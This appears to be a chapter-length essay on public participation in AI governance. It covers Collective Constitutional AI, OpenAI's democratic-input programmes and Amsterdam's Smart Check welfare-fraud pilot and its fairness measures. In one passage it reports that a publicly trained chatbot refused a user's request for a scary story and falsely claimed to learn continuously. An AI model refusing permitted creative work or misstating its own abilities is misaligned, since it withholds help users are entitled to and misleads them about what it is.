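Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops ways for the public to influence technology, asked people to write rules for a chatbot. They built on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a written list of principles called a constitution. An AI model chooses which possible answer better fits a principle, and these choices guide the chatbot's training. Anthropic's staff had compiled the existing list from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

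*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults produced an alternative set of principles for AI behavior. The sample represented the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but the survey company could not balance it by race. Participants also had to have recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. The researchers added this condition because pilot runs without it had attracted more spam, but it also kept out people who know little about AI and may have to deal with it when they contact a bank or benefits office.

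Participants voted on short statements about how the chatbot should behave. The researchers supplied the first 21, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. After voting on 30 statements, participants could add their own, and they submitted 1,127. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275. For example, they excluded "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything.

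### How Polis measures agreement

The votes took place on Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote. Polis places participants who agree and disagree with the same statements close together on a map, then divides the map into clusters. Here it found two. The researchers ranked each statement by its group-aware consensus:

*group-aware consensus = estimated share agreeing in group 1 × estimated share agreeing in group 2*

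With more groups, the formula multiplies their shares as well. Suppose group 1 has 700 people and group 2 has 300:

| | Agreement in group 1 | Agreement in group 2 | Agreement overall | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.81 |
| Statement B | 99% | 69% | 90% | 0.68 |

The two statements have the same overall support, but B scores lower because nearly a third of the smaller group does not agree with it. The lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was 0.723, so only A would have qualified. The researchers arrived at this cutoff by counting 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's constitution and accepting the highest-scoring statements until they had the same number.

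*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a paper that compares AI training with legal interpretation, describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". This is true in that widely supported statements govern everyone, but the score protects a large dissenting group more than a simple count would. It does little to protect a small minority spread across both groups. If 40 people out of 1,000 have a disability, and all of them oppose a statement that everyone else supports, agreement could still be 96 per cent in each group, which would give a score of 0.92.

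The method also leaves out the questions on which people are most divided. Participants voted on one statement that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another that it should put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. Neither won enough agreement in both groups, so the constitution omits them. The researchers did not ask participants what the chatbot should do when two accepted principles conflict, and left such trade-offs to the model. A benefits office that builds a fraud model has to make such a trade-off when it decides how many innocent families to investigate for each case of fraud it finds.

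### From statements to a trained model

The researchers merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The final list had 75 principles and shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's. It put more emphasis on objectivity and on people with disabilities.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The Public and Standard models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The Public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes, including disability. Human raters slightly preferred the Standard model for harmlessness, a preference equivalent to winning about 53 per cent of comparisons and barely statistically significant.

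When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model said it was not, while the Standard model declined to take a view. Other results may have surprised the voters. They had approved a principle favouring the least scary response, and the Public model refused a user's request for a scary story about death. They had also wanted an AI that learns from its mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model replied "Absolutely!" and claimed to learn continuously, whereas the Standard model explained that its knowledge came from its original training.

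People who vote for an attractive general statement cannot easily foresee such effects. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour and letting them discuss the statements with each other, neither of which happened here. The researchers also had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on writing and testing constitutions, reported that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow a particular principle.

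According to the instructions, participants would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". Anthropic trained a model on their principles as an experiment, but participants did not vote on the finished constitution or on whether to release the model. In March 2024 Anthropic announced that it had used this research to add a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution for Claude 3, its new family of models. The public's input reached a commercial product, but Anthropic decided how much of it to use. On Arnstein's ladder this is consultation, although participants could write their own statements as well as respond to the company's.

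### OpenAI's grants for democratic inputs

In *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, offered ten grants of $100,000 for outside teams to design and test ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. Each team had to involve at least 500 participants. OpenAI listed eight sets of questions, such as when a chatbot may give medical advice and how far it should adapt to a user's tastes, and teams could add their own. OpenAI limited the programme to how models behave and stated that the results were "not (at least for now) intended to be binding".

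OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 applicants competed for the grants. Many of the winning teams found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from day to day, so a single vote may soon be out of date. Some found that people recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI. Most teams struggled to reach people with poor access to technology. A team in the Philippines found that speech-recognition software transcribed several local languages badly.

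Collective Dialogues always found a small group of participants who thought it wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions, whatever the reason. Majority voting produced results that this group strongly opposed. Collective Dialogues also looked for policies with support across political parties. Every guideline it produced with American participants, including those on the divisive subject of vaccine information, had the support of over 72 per cent of Democrats, Independents and Republicans. This agreement is encouraging, but it would not satisfy the small group, whose members may belong to any party.

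The grants were more open than DeepMind's game because outside teams designed the processes and published their code, but participants in the funded projects had no power over OpenAI's products. After the programme, OpenAI formed a Collective Alignment team to build a system for feeding public input into its models. In February 2025, OpenAI described pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules.

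### OpenAI's 2025 survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company used public input to test its Model Spec, a published document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, took part in a survey, and all of them had to be able to read English.

Participants saw between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. They did not read the Model Spec. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

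The 80 per cent measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Model Spec on prompts that OpenAI chose, not public approval of the document. OpenAI acknowledges that the reasoning model had been trained with data on human preferences, which probably influenced its rankings. Its rankings might therefore match people's partly because of that training, regardless of what is in the Model Spec.

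OpenAI's researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI decided which to accept through an internal review. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, reports that OpenAI clarified its rules on political content but did not adopt proposals on tailored political content and erotica. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant.

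OpenAI kept the final decision because people who judge one answer at a time may not consider whether the same rule would let someone manipulate voters on a large scale. It wanted more deliberation and expert advice before making larger changes. But participants could have considered these risks if the company had given them the evidence and time to discuss it. In 2023 OpenAI defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and ultimately decides. The 2025 survey did not meet this definition, because people ranked answers alone and OpenAI decided.

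OpenAI published the survey data, so outsiders can check its interpretation of what people wanted. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as work the company is still investing in to "help keep humanity in control".

| | Who set the agenda | Who could reject the result | What the company had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's game | The researchers | The players, for the last four rounds | Nothing outside the game |
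| Anthropic's public constitution | The researchers chose the topic and first statements, and participants wrote most of the rest | Participants could vote down a statement, but Anthropic decided what to use in its products | Nothing beyond the experiment |
| OpenAI's grants | OpenAI and the teams | OpenAI | Nothing, under the terms of the programme |
| OpenAI's survey | OpenAI | OpenAI's internal review | Nothing |

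None of the projects let the public decide whether to build a model, where to sell it or when to withdraw it. They reach the middle of Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation at best.

### Participation as a design fix

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, first circulated in 2020, Mona Sloane and colleagues argue that developers cannot repair an unjust system by adding participants to the design process. They distinguish three kinds of participation. In participation as work, people supply labour that improves a system. In participation as consultation, they give opinions. Participation as justice requires lasting relationships in which the people affected share power.

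The same activity can be both work and consultation. DeepMind trained its virtual players on about 4,000 sets of data from pilot players. The pilot players' choices shaped the final rule, but they were also doing a job on terms that DeepMind had set. Sloane and colleagues call it participation-washing when a company presents such contributions as shared power. OpenAI listed participation-washing among the dangers its grant applicants should address.

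Whether a project deserves the term depends partly on what its organisers claim for it. Huang and colleagues don't claim that their participants represent the will of the American public, and they warn that their method could distract from the need for public input into how companies are run. OpenAI described its survey as an early experiment and listed many of its limitations. These statements make it harder to accuse the organisers of deception, though they don't give participants any more power.

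### How agencies record objections without acting on them

In an October 2026 paper, Pandey and Saxena, information scientists at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, try to explain why public consultation so often changes little. Their explanation is that institutions record participation in forms that are easy to count and check, such as attendance figures, coded comments and audit logs, which favours opinions about how to improve a system over demands not to use it. They call this the "legibility trap" and think it can happen even when officials act in good faith.

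Suppose 60 people attend a meeting about a city's fraud model. Forty say the city should not score poor families at all, and 20 ask for a clearer letter. The form for recording comments has boxes for "accuracy", "privacy" and "communication". An official can enter the 20 requests under "communication" and later report that the city acted on them. The form has no box for the other 40 comments, so the report lists 60 attendees and an improved letter but omits the majority's objection.

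The chatbot projects had a similar limit. Anthropic's participants voted on rules for an AI that the company had already decided to build, and moderators removed statements that could not become training principles. OpenAI's participants could rank four answers, but they could not use the ranking to say that a chatbot should have no role in the matter.

Pandey and Saxena examined 22 documents from three American cases. They find that in Allegheny County the trap operated during procurement and design, before any public engagement began. In Detroit, the city documented a full participation process for Project Green Light, a police surveillance programme, but the process changed nothing. They consider Oakland, California, a partial escape, because a local ordinance gives the public a legal role in decisions about surveillance technology, but the campaigners who organised support for the ordinance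 saw its exception for "exigent circumstances" as a loophole for the authorities.

Official documents are good evidence of how an agency records objections but weaker evidence of why it ignores them. An agency might record every demand to cancel a system and still refuse because its leaders want it, and better records would not change that. Pandey and Saxena also argue that Oakland's partial success does not contradict their theory, because the problem only moved to another part of the process. This makes it hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. Their practical point is still useful, since a city can easily add a box for "do not use this system" and require officials to answer what people write in it.

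### Himmelreich's case against more participation

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich rejects the idea that more people should take part in more decisions about AI. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), he makes five objections:

- The case for it is weak, because most uses of AI do not exercise the kind of power that needs special democratic approval.
- Wider participation duplicates the work of existing institutions, such as parliaments, courts and regulators.
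- It takes a great deal of time and money, which can itself cause injustice.
- It can create moral problems of its own, since participants may overlook important interests.
- It is the wrong response to the injustices that lead people to demand it.

One objection is that consulting the public takes too much time. If a city with 50 algorithms held a two-day meeting of 100 residents about each, it would need 10,000 days of people's time. Residents with secure jobs and no small children could attend most easily, so the meetings might give more influence to people who already have it. OpenAI's grant teams similarly struggled to recruit people with poor access to technology.

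His first objection is more convincing for a chatbot people can choose not to use than for a court or welfare office, whose decisions they must accept. The second assumes that existing institutions are doing their job. In the Netherlands, parliament and the data protection authority dealt with the childcare-benefits model only after it had run for years.

Himmelreich wants AI to be under democratic control, but he would make the agencies that carry out laws more democratic instead of asking the public to take part in many separate decisions. His view is compatible with Green's proposal that an elected council approve high-stakes systems, because councillors can do the detailed work on behalf of residents. It is much less compatible with the company surveys.

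### First steps and reports from users

Defenders of the company projects can reply that consultation is a first step. As far as Huang and colleagues know, nobody before 2023 had trained a language model on principles that a large public sample had voted for, and they showed that a company could do so without making the model noticeably less capable. OpenAI called its grants stepping stones and a complement to government regulation. A company that has learned how to turn votes into training data could later make those votes binding.

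This reply weakens the longer the next step takes. More than two years after OpenAI said its experiments were not binding for now, its survey still left every decision to an internal review. Competition may discourage a company from going further, since a binding vote could forbid a profitable feature that its rivals still offer. A law that applied to all the companies would remove this disadvantage.

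Letting people report problems after a system is in use could also give them more influence. Voters who approve the principle "least scary" may not expect a chatbot to refuse a ghost story, but users will notice when it does. If a regulator collects their complaints and publishes the totals, a company will find it harder to dismiss a common problem as a few isolated cases. Reports can also come from people who would never join an online panel. But some errors in Dutch parking fines recurred for years despite repeated objections, so somebody must have a duty to respond to the reports and the power to order a change.

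### Weak and strong democratic control

Binding control has to come from outside the company or agency. Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024), in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, distinguishes a weak form from a strong form. Weak democratic control covers only how governments use AI and has three requirements:

1. Citizens must know which systems the state uses and what they can do.
2. The state must use them under laws that voters can influence through fair elections.
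3. An authority independent of the government must supervise that use.

Public registers can meet part of the first requirement. Chile, Connecticut, Helsinki and Amsterdam have each provided for such a register, and Amsterdam also consulted welfare recipients about a fraud model. Bogiatzis-Gibbons bases an approach to the third requirement on the Chinese political thinker Sun Yat-sen, who proposed a separate branch of government to check the others. Such a body could stop an unlawful fraud model even if the ministers responsible wanted to keep it.

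Strong democratic control extends to private companies and to whether AI should be used at all in areas such as child protection. Bogiatzis-Gibbons suggests citizens' assemblies for these decisions, in which residents, usually chosen by lottery, hear evidence and discuss a question before making recommendations. The public would set limits without supervising every technical decision. He accepts that assemblies would be too expensive to hold for every algorithm, and that many algorithms do not matter enough to need one. He also accepts that experts could capture an assembly, so he proposes that members hear from competing experts.

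Bogiatzis-Gibbons and Himmelreich agree on more than their papers' titles suggest, since the weak form would also work mainly through elections, laws and public administration. Unlike Himmelreich, Bogiatzis-Gibbons thinks the public should have further institutions of its own, because AI affects how people live together in ways that complaints about individual decisions cannot address. In Kentucky, for example, officials withdrew a faulty fraud detection system, but the automation and loss of skill it had brought to social work remained.

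An assembly's recommendations are only advice unless somebody has agreed in advance to act on them. British Columbia did this in 2004 when it asked an assembly of randomly selected citizens to consider a new voting system and promised a referendum on whatever they proposed. In 2005 about 58 per cent of voters supported the proposal, short of the 60 per cent the government required, so the old system stayed. The government set the question and the threshold, but it could not quietly drop the assembly's proposal. A legislature could use the same procedure for questions such as whether welfare offices may score people for fraud risk. Courts would still need to protect the people being scored, who would be a small minority of the voters.

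## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam began designing a welfare-fraud model called Smart Check in 2019, the year the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal came to light, and wanted to show that such a model could be fair. The city combined all three remedies by documenting and testing the model, consulting representatives of welfare recipients and leaving decisions to staff. The representatives told the city to abandon the model, but it went on to try Smart Check on real applications in 2023 and ended the project that November.

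Most of the evidence comes from journalists. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the tests behind its investigation with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives the full story. The city shared the code and several versions of the model, but data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. The journalists therefore wrote tests for the city to run on the real data, and received totals for each group. They had to trust those totals, though they saw no sign that anyone had altered them. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, so small differences in the figures deserve little weight.

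### Choosing whom to investigate

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and sends doubtful ones to the enforcement department. Investigators can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the person's home unannounced. Payments may be delayed in the meantime, and more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker's first check. The city wanted to run fewer investigations and find a real problem in a larger share of them. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

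The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, which the city had labelled "investigation-worthy" or not. It used 15 variables, including a person's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid variables that could stand in for them, such as postcodes.

The training data had two weaknesses. The labels depended on staff judgement, so if staff had wrongly suspected one group more often, the model could learn the same bias. The data also contained a far higher share of problem cases than the model would process in practice. More than half of the past cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of beneficiaries.

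### How an explainable boosting machine produces a score

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of machine-learning model that adds up a separate contribution from each variable. In its basic form, the calculation is:

*total = starting value + contribution of variable 1 + … + contribution of variable 15*

*score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))*

The second line converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. During training, the program cycles through the variables many times, making a small correction to one variable's contribution at each step. This produces a curve for each variable that anyone can plot, showing, for example, how much each extra address raises the total. Some versions also add contributions from pairs of variables.

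Amsterdam flagged applications that scored above 0.56. With invented contributions, one applicant's total might look like this:

| Part of the calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −0.20 |
| Has received benefits before | +0.35 |
| Has €2,000 in savings | −0.15 |
| Has four registered addresses | +0.40 |
| The other 12 variables together | −0.05 |
| **Total** | **+0.35** |

The score is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.35)), or 0.59, so the model flags her. If three of the addresses belong to someone else, and the one left contributes only 0.05, her total falls to 0 and her score to 0.50, so the model does not flag her. She can then prove that the mistake changed the result, which Eric Loomis could not do with COMPAS.

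The curves cannot show which people have four addresses. If migrants move house more often than other applicants, the address curve will raise their scores even though the model contains no information about nationality. The city had to count the model's mistakes in each group to find out whether this happened.

### The safeguards

The city had six main safeguards:

- **Impact assessments.** Staff assessed the risks to privacy and human rights, among others.
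- **Bias tests.** The city compared the model's mistakes across groups and did the same for its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do.
- **Outside advice.** The consulting firm Deloitte and the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission approved the project. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, opposed it.
- **Consultation.** From autumn 2021 the city discussed its plans with the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others who represented them.
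- **Human investigators.** One employee would check whether a flagged application really needed an investigation, a second would investigate and a third would decide on the benefit.
- **A pilot.** The city would try the model on live applications before deciding whether to adopt it.

The description of the human investigators comes from *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. The entry also says that staff would receive training and instructions to guard against automation bias.

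Unlike the officers who review parking fines from photographs, these employees could obtain information that the model lacked. But an investigation burdens applicants even when the investigator clears them after a home visit and so prevents a wrongful refusal. Only the first employee could spare an applicant a needless investigation.

### Four measures of fairness

Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the first version of the model, using the city's totals:

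| Measure | What it shows | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | How many of the group the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | How many of those flagged had nothing to investigate | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive rate | How many of those with nothing to investigate the model flags | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False positive share | How many of the whole group the model flags wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |

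The model appears to have treated Dutch applicants worse when judged by the false discovery rate, but better when judged by the other three measures. The city chose to equalise the false positive share to spread needless investigations evenly across groups. It thought the false discovery rate measured the model's efficiency more than the harm to vulnerable people.

This choice had a consequence that is easy to miss, because:

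*false positive share = false positive rate × share of the group with nothing to investigate*

The figures in the table imply that about 53 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in the test had applications with nothing to investigate. If the city wrongly flagged 15 per cent of all applicants in each group, a Dutch applicant with a faultless application would have a 28 per cent chance of being flagged (0.15 ÷ 0.53), while a non-Dutch applicant with a faultless application would have a 37 per cent chance (0.15 ÷ 0.40). The city could therefore meet its own standard and still be more likely to wrongly flag faultless applications from non-Dutch people.

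Any choice of measure would have led to such a conflict because, as with COMPAS, the groups had different underlying rates, in this case the share of applications worth investigating. All four measures can be equal across groups only if those rates are the same or the model never wrongly flags anyone.

### Reweighting the training data

In May 2022 the city tested the first version of the model on applications from the previous year. Specialists re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than people with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, had been more likely to wrongly flag women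 and Dutch nationals.

The city tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data, which means making some past cases count for more than others. In this simplified example, the weights make problems look equally common in both groups:

| Past cases | Number | Weight | Number after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 50 | 1.1 | 55 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 50 | 0.9 | 45 |
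| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.917 | 55 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.125 | 45 |

After weighting, raising the score for anything more common among non-Western applicants reduces the program's errors much less than it would have before.

The reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests it also appeared about 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality, and men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

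Lighthouse Reports found that the correction also substantially widened the gap in the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong. Among 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, for example, the first model would flag 530, including 177 wrongly. If reweighting removed 80 flags, half of them wrong, the number of wrong flags would fall to 137, the same as among 1,000 Dutch applicants. But only 30 per cent of the remaining 450 flags would be wrong, compared with 40 per cent for Dutch applicants, so the gap would grow from 6 to 9 percentage points. Another 40 non-Dutch applications with real problems would also go unflagged.

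Correcting for one group can harm another because the model scores everyone with the same 15 curves. Suppose many Western applicants with errors in their applications had received benefits before. Giving their cases more weight would make earlier benefits add more to everyone's score. If parents were also more likely to have received benefits before, their scores would rise whatever their nationality. Something like this may have happened in Amsterdam, where full-time parents were already more likely to be wrongly flagged and the gap grew after the reweighting. The city later said its bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

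De Zwart had warned the city that a model that treats migrants fairly on average could still treat migrant women unfairly, and that smaller groups of migrant women might fare even worse. These biases are hard to detect because the groups soon become small. Dividing 1,600 applicants by sex, parenthood, Western or non-Western nationality and four age bands produces 32 groups, averaging 50 people each. If the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of a group that size, that would be only seven or eight people.

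### The live pilot

The pilot processed nearly 1,600 applications in 2023. It ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, and from April to July according to the Algorithm Register. Unlike in the earlier test, a flag could lead to an investigation.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations, which were about as likely to find a problem as before.

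The comparison with caseworkers may be weaker than it sounds. According to the Pulitzer Center story, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. But Lighthouse Reports' account of its method describes the model as fully replacing the caseworkers' check, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. If so, the city could judge the model only against the caseworkers' earlier record, and the applicants may have changed since.

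The training data probably explains the extra flags. Suppose half of the past cases were worth investigating but only 7 per cent of new applications were. A score of 0.56 that was accurate for the past cases would then mean a chance of only about 9 per cent that a new application was worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have solved this by raising the threshold.

Nobody has fully explained why the bias reversed. Chance may have played some part, because even 1,600 applications is a small sample for comparing error rates. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 120 of 800 men and 146 of 800 women. Women would be 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, but a gap at least that large would appear about one time in 12 even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag either sex.

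Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. He accepted that the city could not say definitely that the model wasn't discriminating. More data would have given a clearer answer, but mistakes could have harmed applicants while the city collected it.

### Whose objection stopped the project

The Participation Council had objected long before the pilot. In March 2022, after three meetings, it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It considered the model disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, the city would score 1,600 people to find 48 cases of fraud, although the city was also looking for honest mistakes.

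In response to the council's comments, the city reduced the number of variables and removed some that could introduce bias, including age. But it continued with the project. De Koning doubted that the council would ever have supported it, because its members were afraid of another scandal. Anke van der Vliet, one of those members, said they had distrusted the idea from the start.

Elected politicians also had little influence until late in the project. The city council heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the pilot was originally due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, complained that officials were informing the council instead of asking it to vote.

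Rutger Groot Wassink, the city executive member responsible for social affairs, announced the end of the pilot in late November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found it hard to justify a model with "enormous bias", and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also describes mounting political pressure. Groot Wassink was accountable in Bovens's sense because he expected to answer to a forum that could judge him.

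The recipients' objection may have added to that pressure but did not stop the project by itself. They objected to scoring welfare applicants at all, while Groot Wassink objected to the results. If the pilot had shown no bias and fewer needless investigations, the city would probably have continued despite the recipients' objection.

The city's later description of the consultation omits this disagreement. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, a city guide for staff who want to involve residents, presents Smart Check as an example and credits the Participation Council with "valuable input". It mentions that the city discontinued the algorithm but not that the council had asked it to. A reader could easily conclude that the consultation went well. This comes close to participation-washing, though the council did change the design.

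Two months after the pilot ended, the city council abolished the Participation Council. The municipality's decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) cites an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly. It does not mention Smart Check, and the timing alone is not evidence of retaliation.

The Participation Council's successor has no more power to stop a model. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), a new Advisory Council of 6 to 12 members can comment on the city's plans without being asked. The city's executive appoints the members and must expressly consider advice that arrives on time, but may reject it. Former members of the Participation Council cannot join, which the city says in the explanatory notes is meant to give other people a turn.

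### Whether the safeguards worked

Officials could fairly describe Smart Check as a responsible experiment. They set out what the model had to achieve, measured whether it did and ended the pilot when it failed. The pilot lasted a few months, whereas the childcare-benefits office ran its risk model for more than six years. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. But a month before the pilot ended, Gemeente Amsterdam (2023) had told the city's audit office that giving up algorithms completely was neither possible nor desirable.

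De Zwart agrees that the city used every recommended tool, including a human rights assessment and precautions against automation bias, but thinks it used them to continue with a fundamentally bad idea. In his view, data about people's past behaviour cannot justify judgements about what particular citizens will do. He asks why the city did not build an algorithm to find people entitled to welfare who have not applied for it.

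The pilot showed that the model failed both of its main aims, but the earlier impact assessments, Deloitte's advice and the second bias test had not kept it from being used on real applicants. Some of those applicants were probably investigated when they otherwise would not have been. The city could first have run the model alongside its caseworkers for a few months without acting on its flags. That would have revealed the extra flags and which groups received them, though not which flags were wrong.

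A silent test could not have settled every doubt. Hilde Weerts, quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, points out that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. Her point supports careful pilots, but also the recipients' objection, because the test has to be run on someone.

Stopping the model also left the caseworkers' bias in place. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called the decision "a bit like no decision", because the city returned to a process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on bias among caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025. Van der Vliet agreed that the existing process discriminated and said her council had always maintained this. She wanted the city to address its distrust of recipients,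 the paperwork it demanded and benefits that did not keep up with the cost of living.

The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker recalled discussing with a colleague other ways the city could have used the money, and gave the example of hiring more staff to contact people in person. None of the tests compared Smart Check with that alternative, because they measured only the model's fairness and accuracy.

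### What algorithm registers disclose and omit

An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithms that government bodies use. The entry for Smart Check gives the system's purpose, the types of data it used, the steps staff followed and the names of the impact assessments. It lists the system's status as "out of use", with an end date of September 2023.

The register entry does not explain why the city stopped. It was last changed in September 2025, but it still describes the model as better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate, and as treating groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. Those claims reflect the tests before the pilot. A resident who relied on the register would conclude that the city had given up a fairer and more accurate system for no stated reason. The journalists learned what had happened from documents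 they requested, interviews and their own tests.

Another Dutch case suggests that such gaps are common. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) examined an entry in an unnamed city's register for Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide whether someone qualifies for welfare. Avola follows rules that its developers derived from the law, whereas Smart Check learned patterns from past cases.

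The researchers worked with eight people from the municipality, the local ombudsman's office and civil society organisations. They drew a diagram of the system, based mainly on the register, and six of the participants added missing people, institutions and connections or marked what they could not understand. The researchers then applied a method from safety engineering, which asks what losses a system could cause, who is supposed to prevent them and how those controls could fail. They combined the diagrams with interviews and internal documents to construct four ways in which the system could fail:

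1. Avola uses outdated information about an applicant. The caseworker trusts the result because the tool "implements the law", and wrongly refuses the benefit.
2. The applicant complains, but the city handles each complaint separately. Nobody notices that many people have the same problem, so the developer never corrects it.
3. The applicant turns to the ombudsman, who cannot find out how the city tested the rules.
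4. Campaigners consider going to court but cannot obtain figures on the tool's errors to support a case.

According to the public register, a person makes the final decision, but the register doesn't cover how much time caseworkers have or what happens when they disagree with Avola's output. It lists the city's human rights assessment as completed but doesn't include the findings. De Troya and colleagues obtained the assessment and found that someone had answered a question about how the city measured errors by writing that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

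The study does not show that any of these possible failures occurred. It involved few people and no welfare applicants, and the ombudsman's staff doubted that a diagram could capture how a decision affects someone's life. But the study does show that the register lacked the information an outsider would need to rule the failures out.

Registers can still be useful inside government, because filling in an entry makes officials find out which algorithms they use and who is responsible for them. De Troya and colleagues recommend involving ombudsmen, journalists and campaign groups in improving registers, since these groups can interpret technical information for the people affected. They also warn that many public bodies lack the time for documentation. But some additions would take little work. Amsterdam already has the pilot's error rates and the reason it stopped using Smart Check, and could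 add both to the entry.
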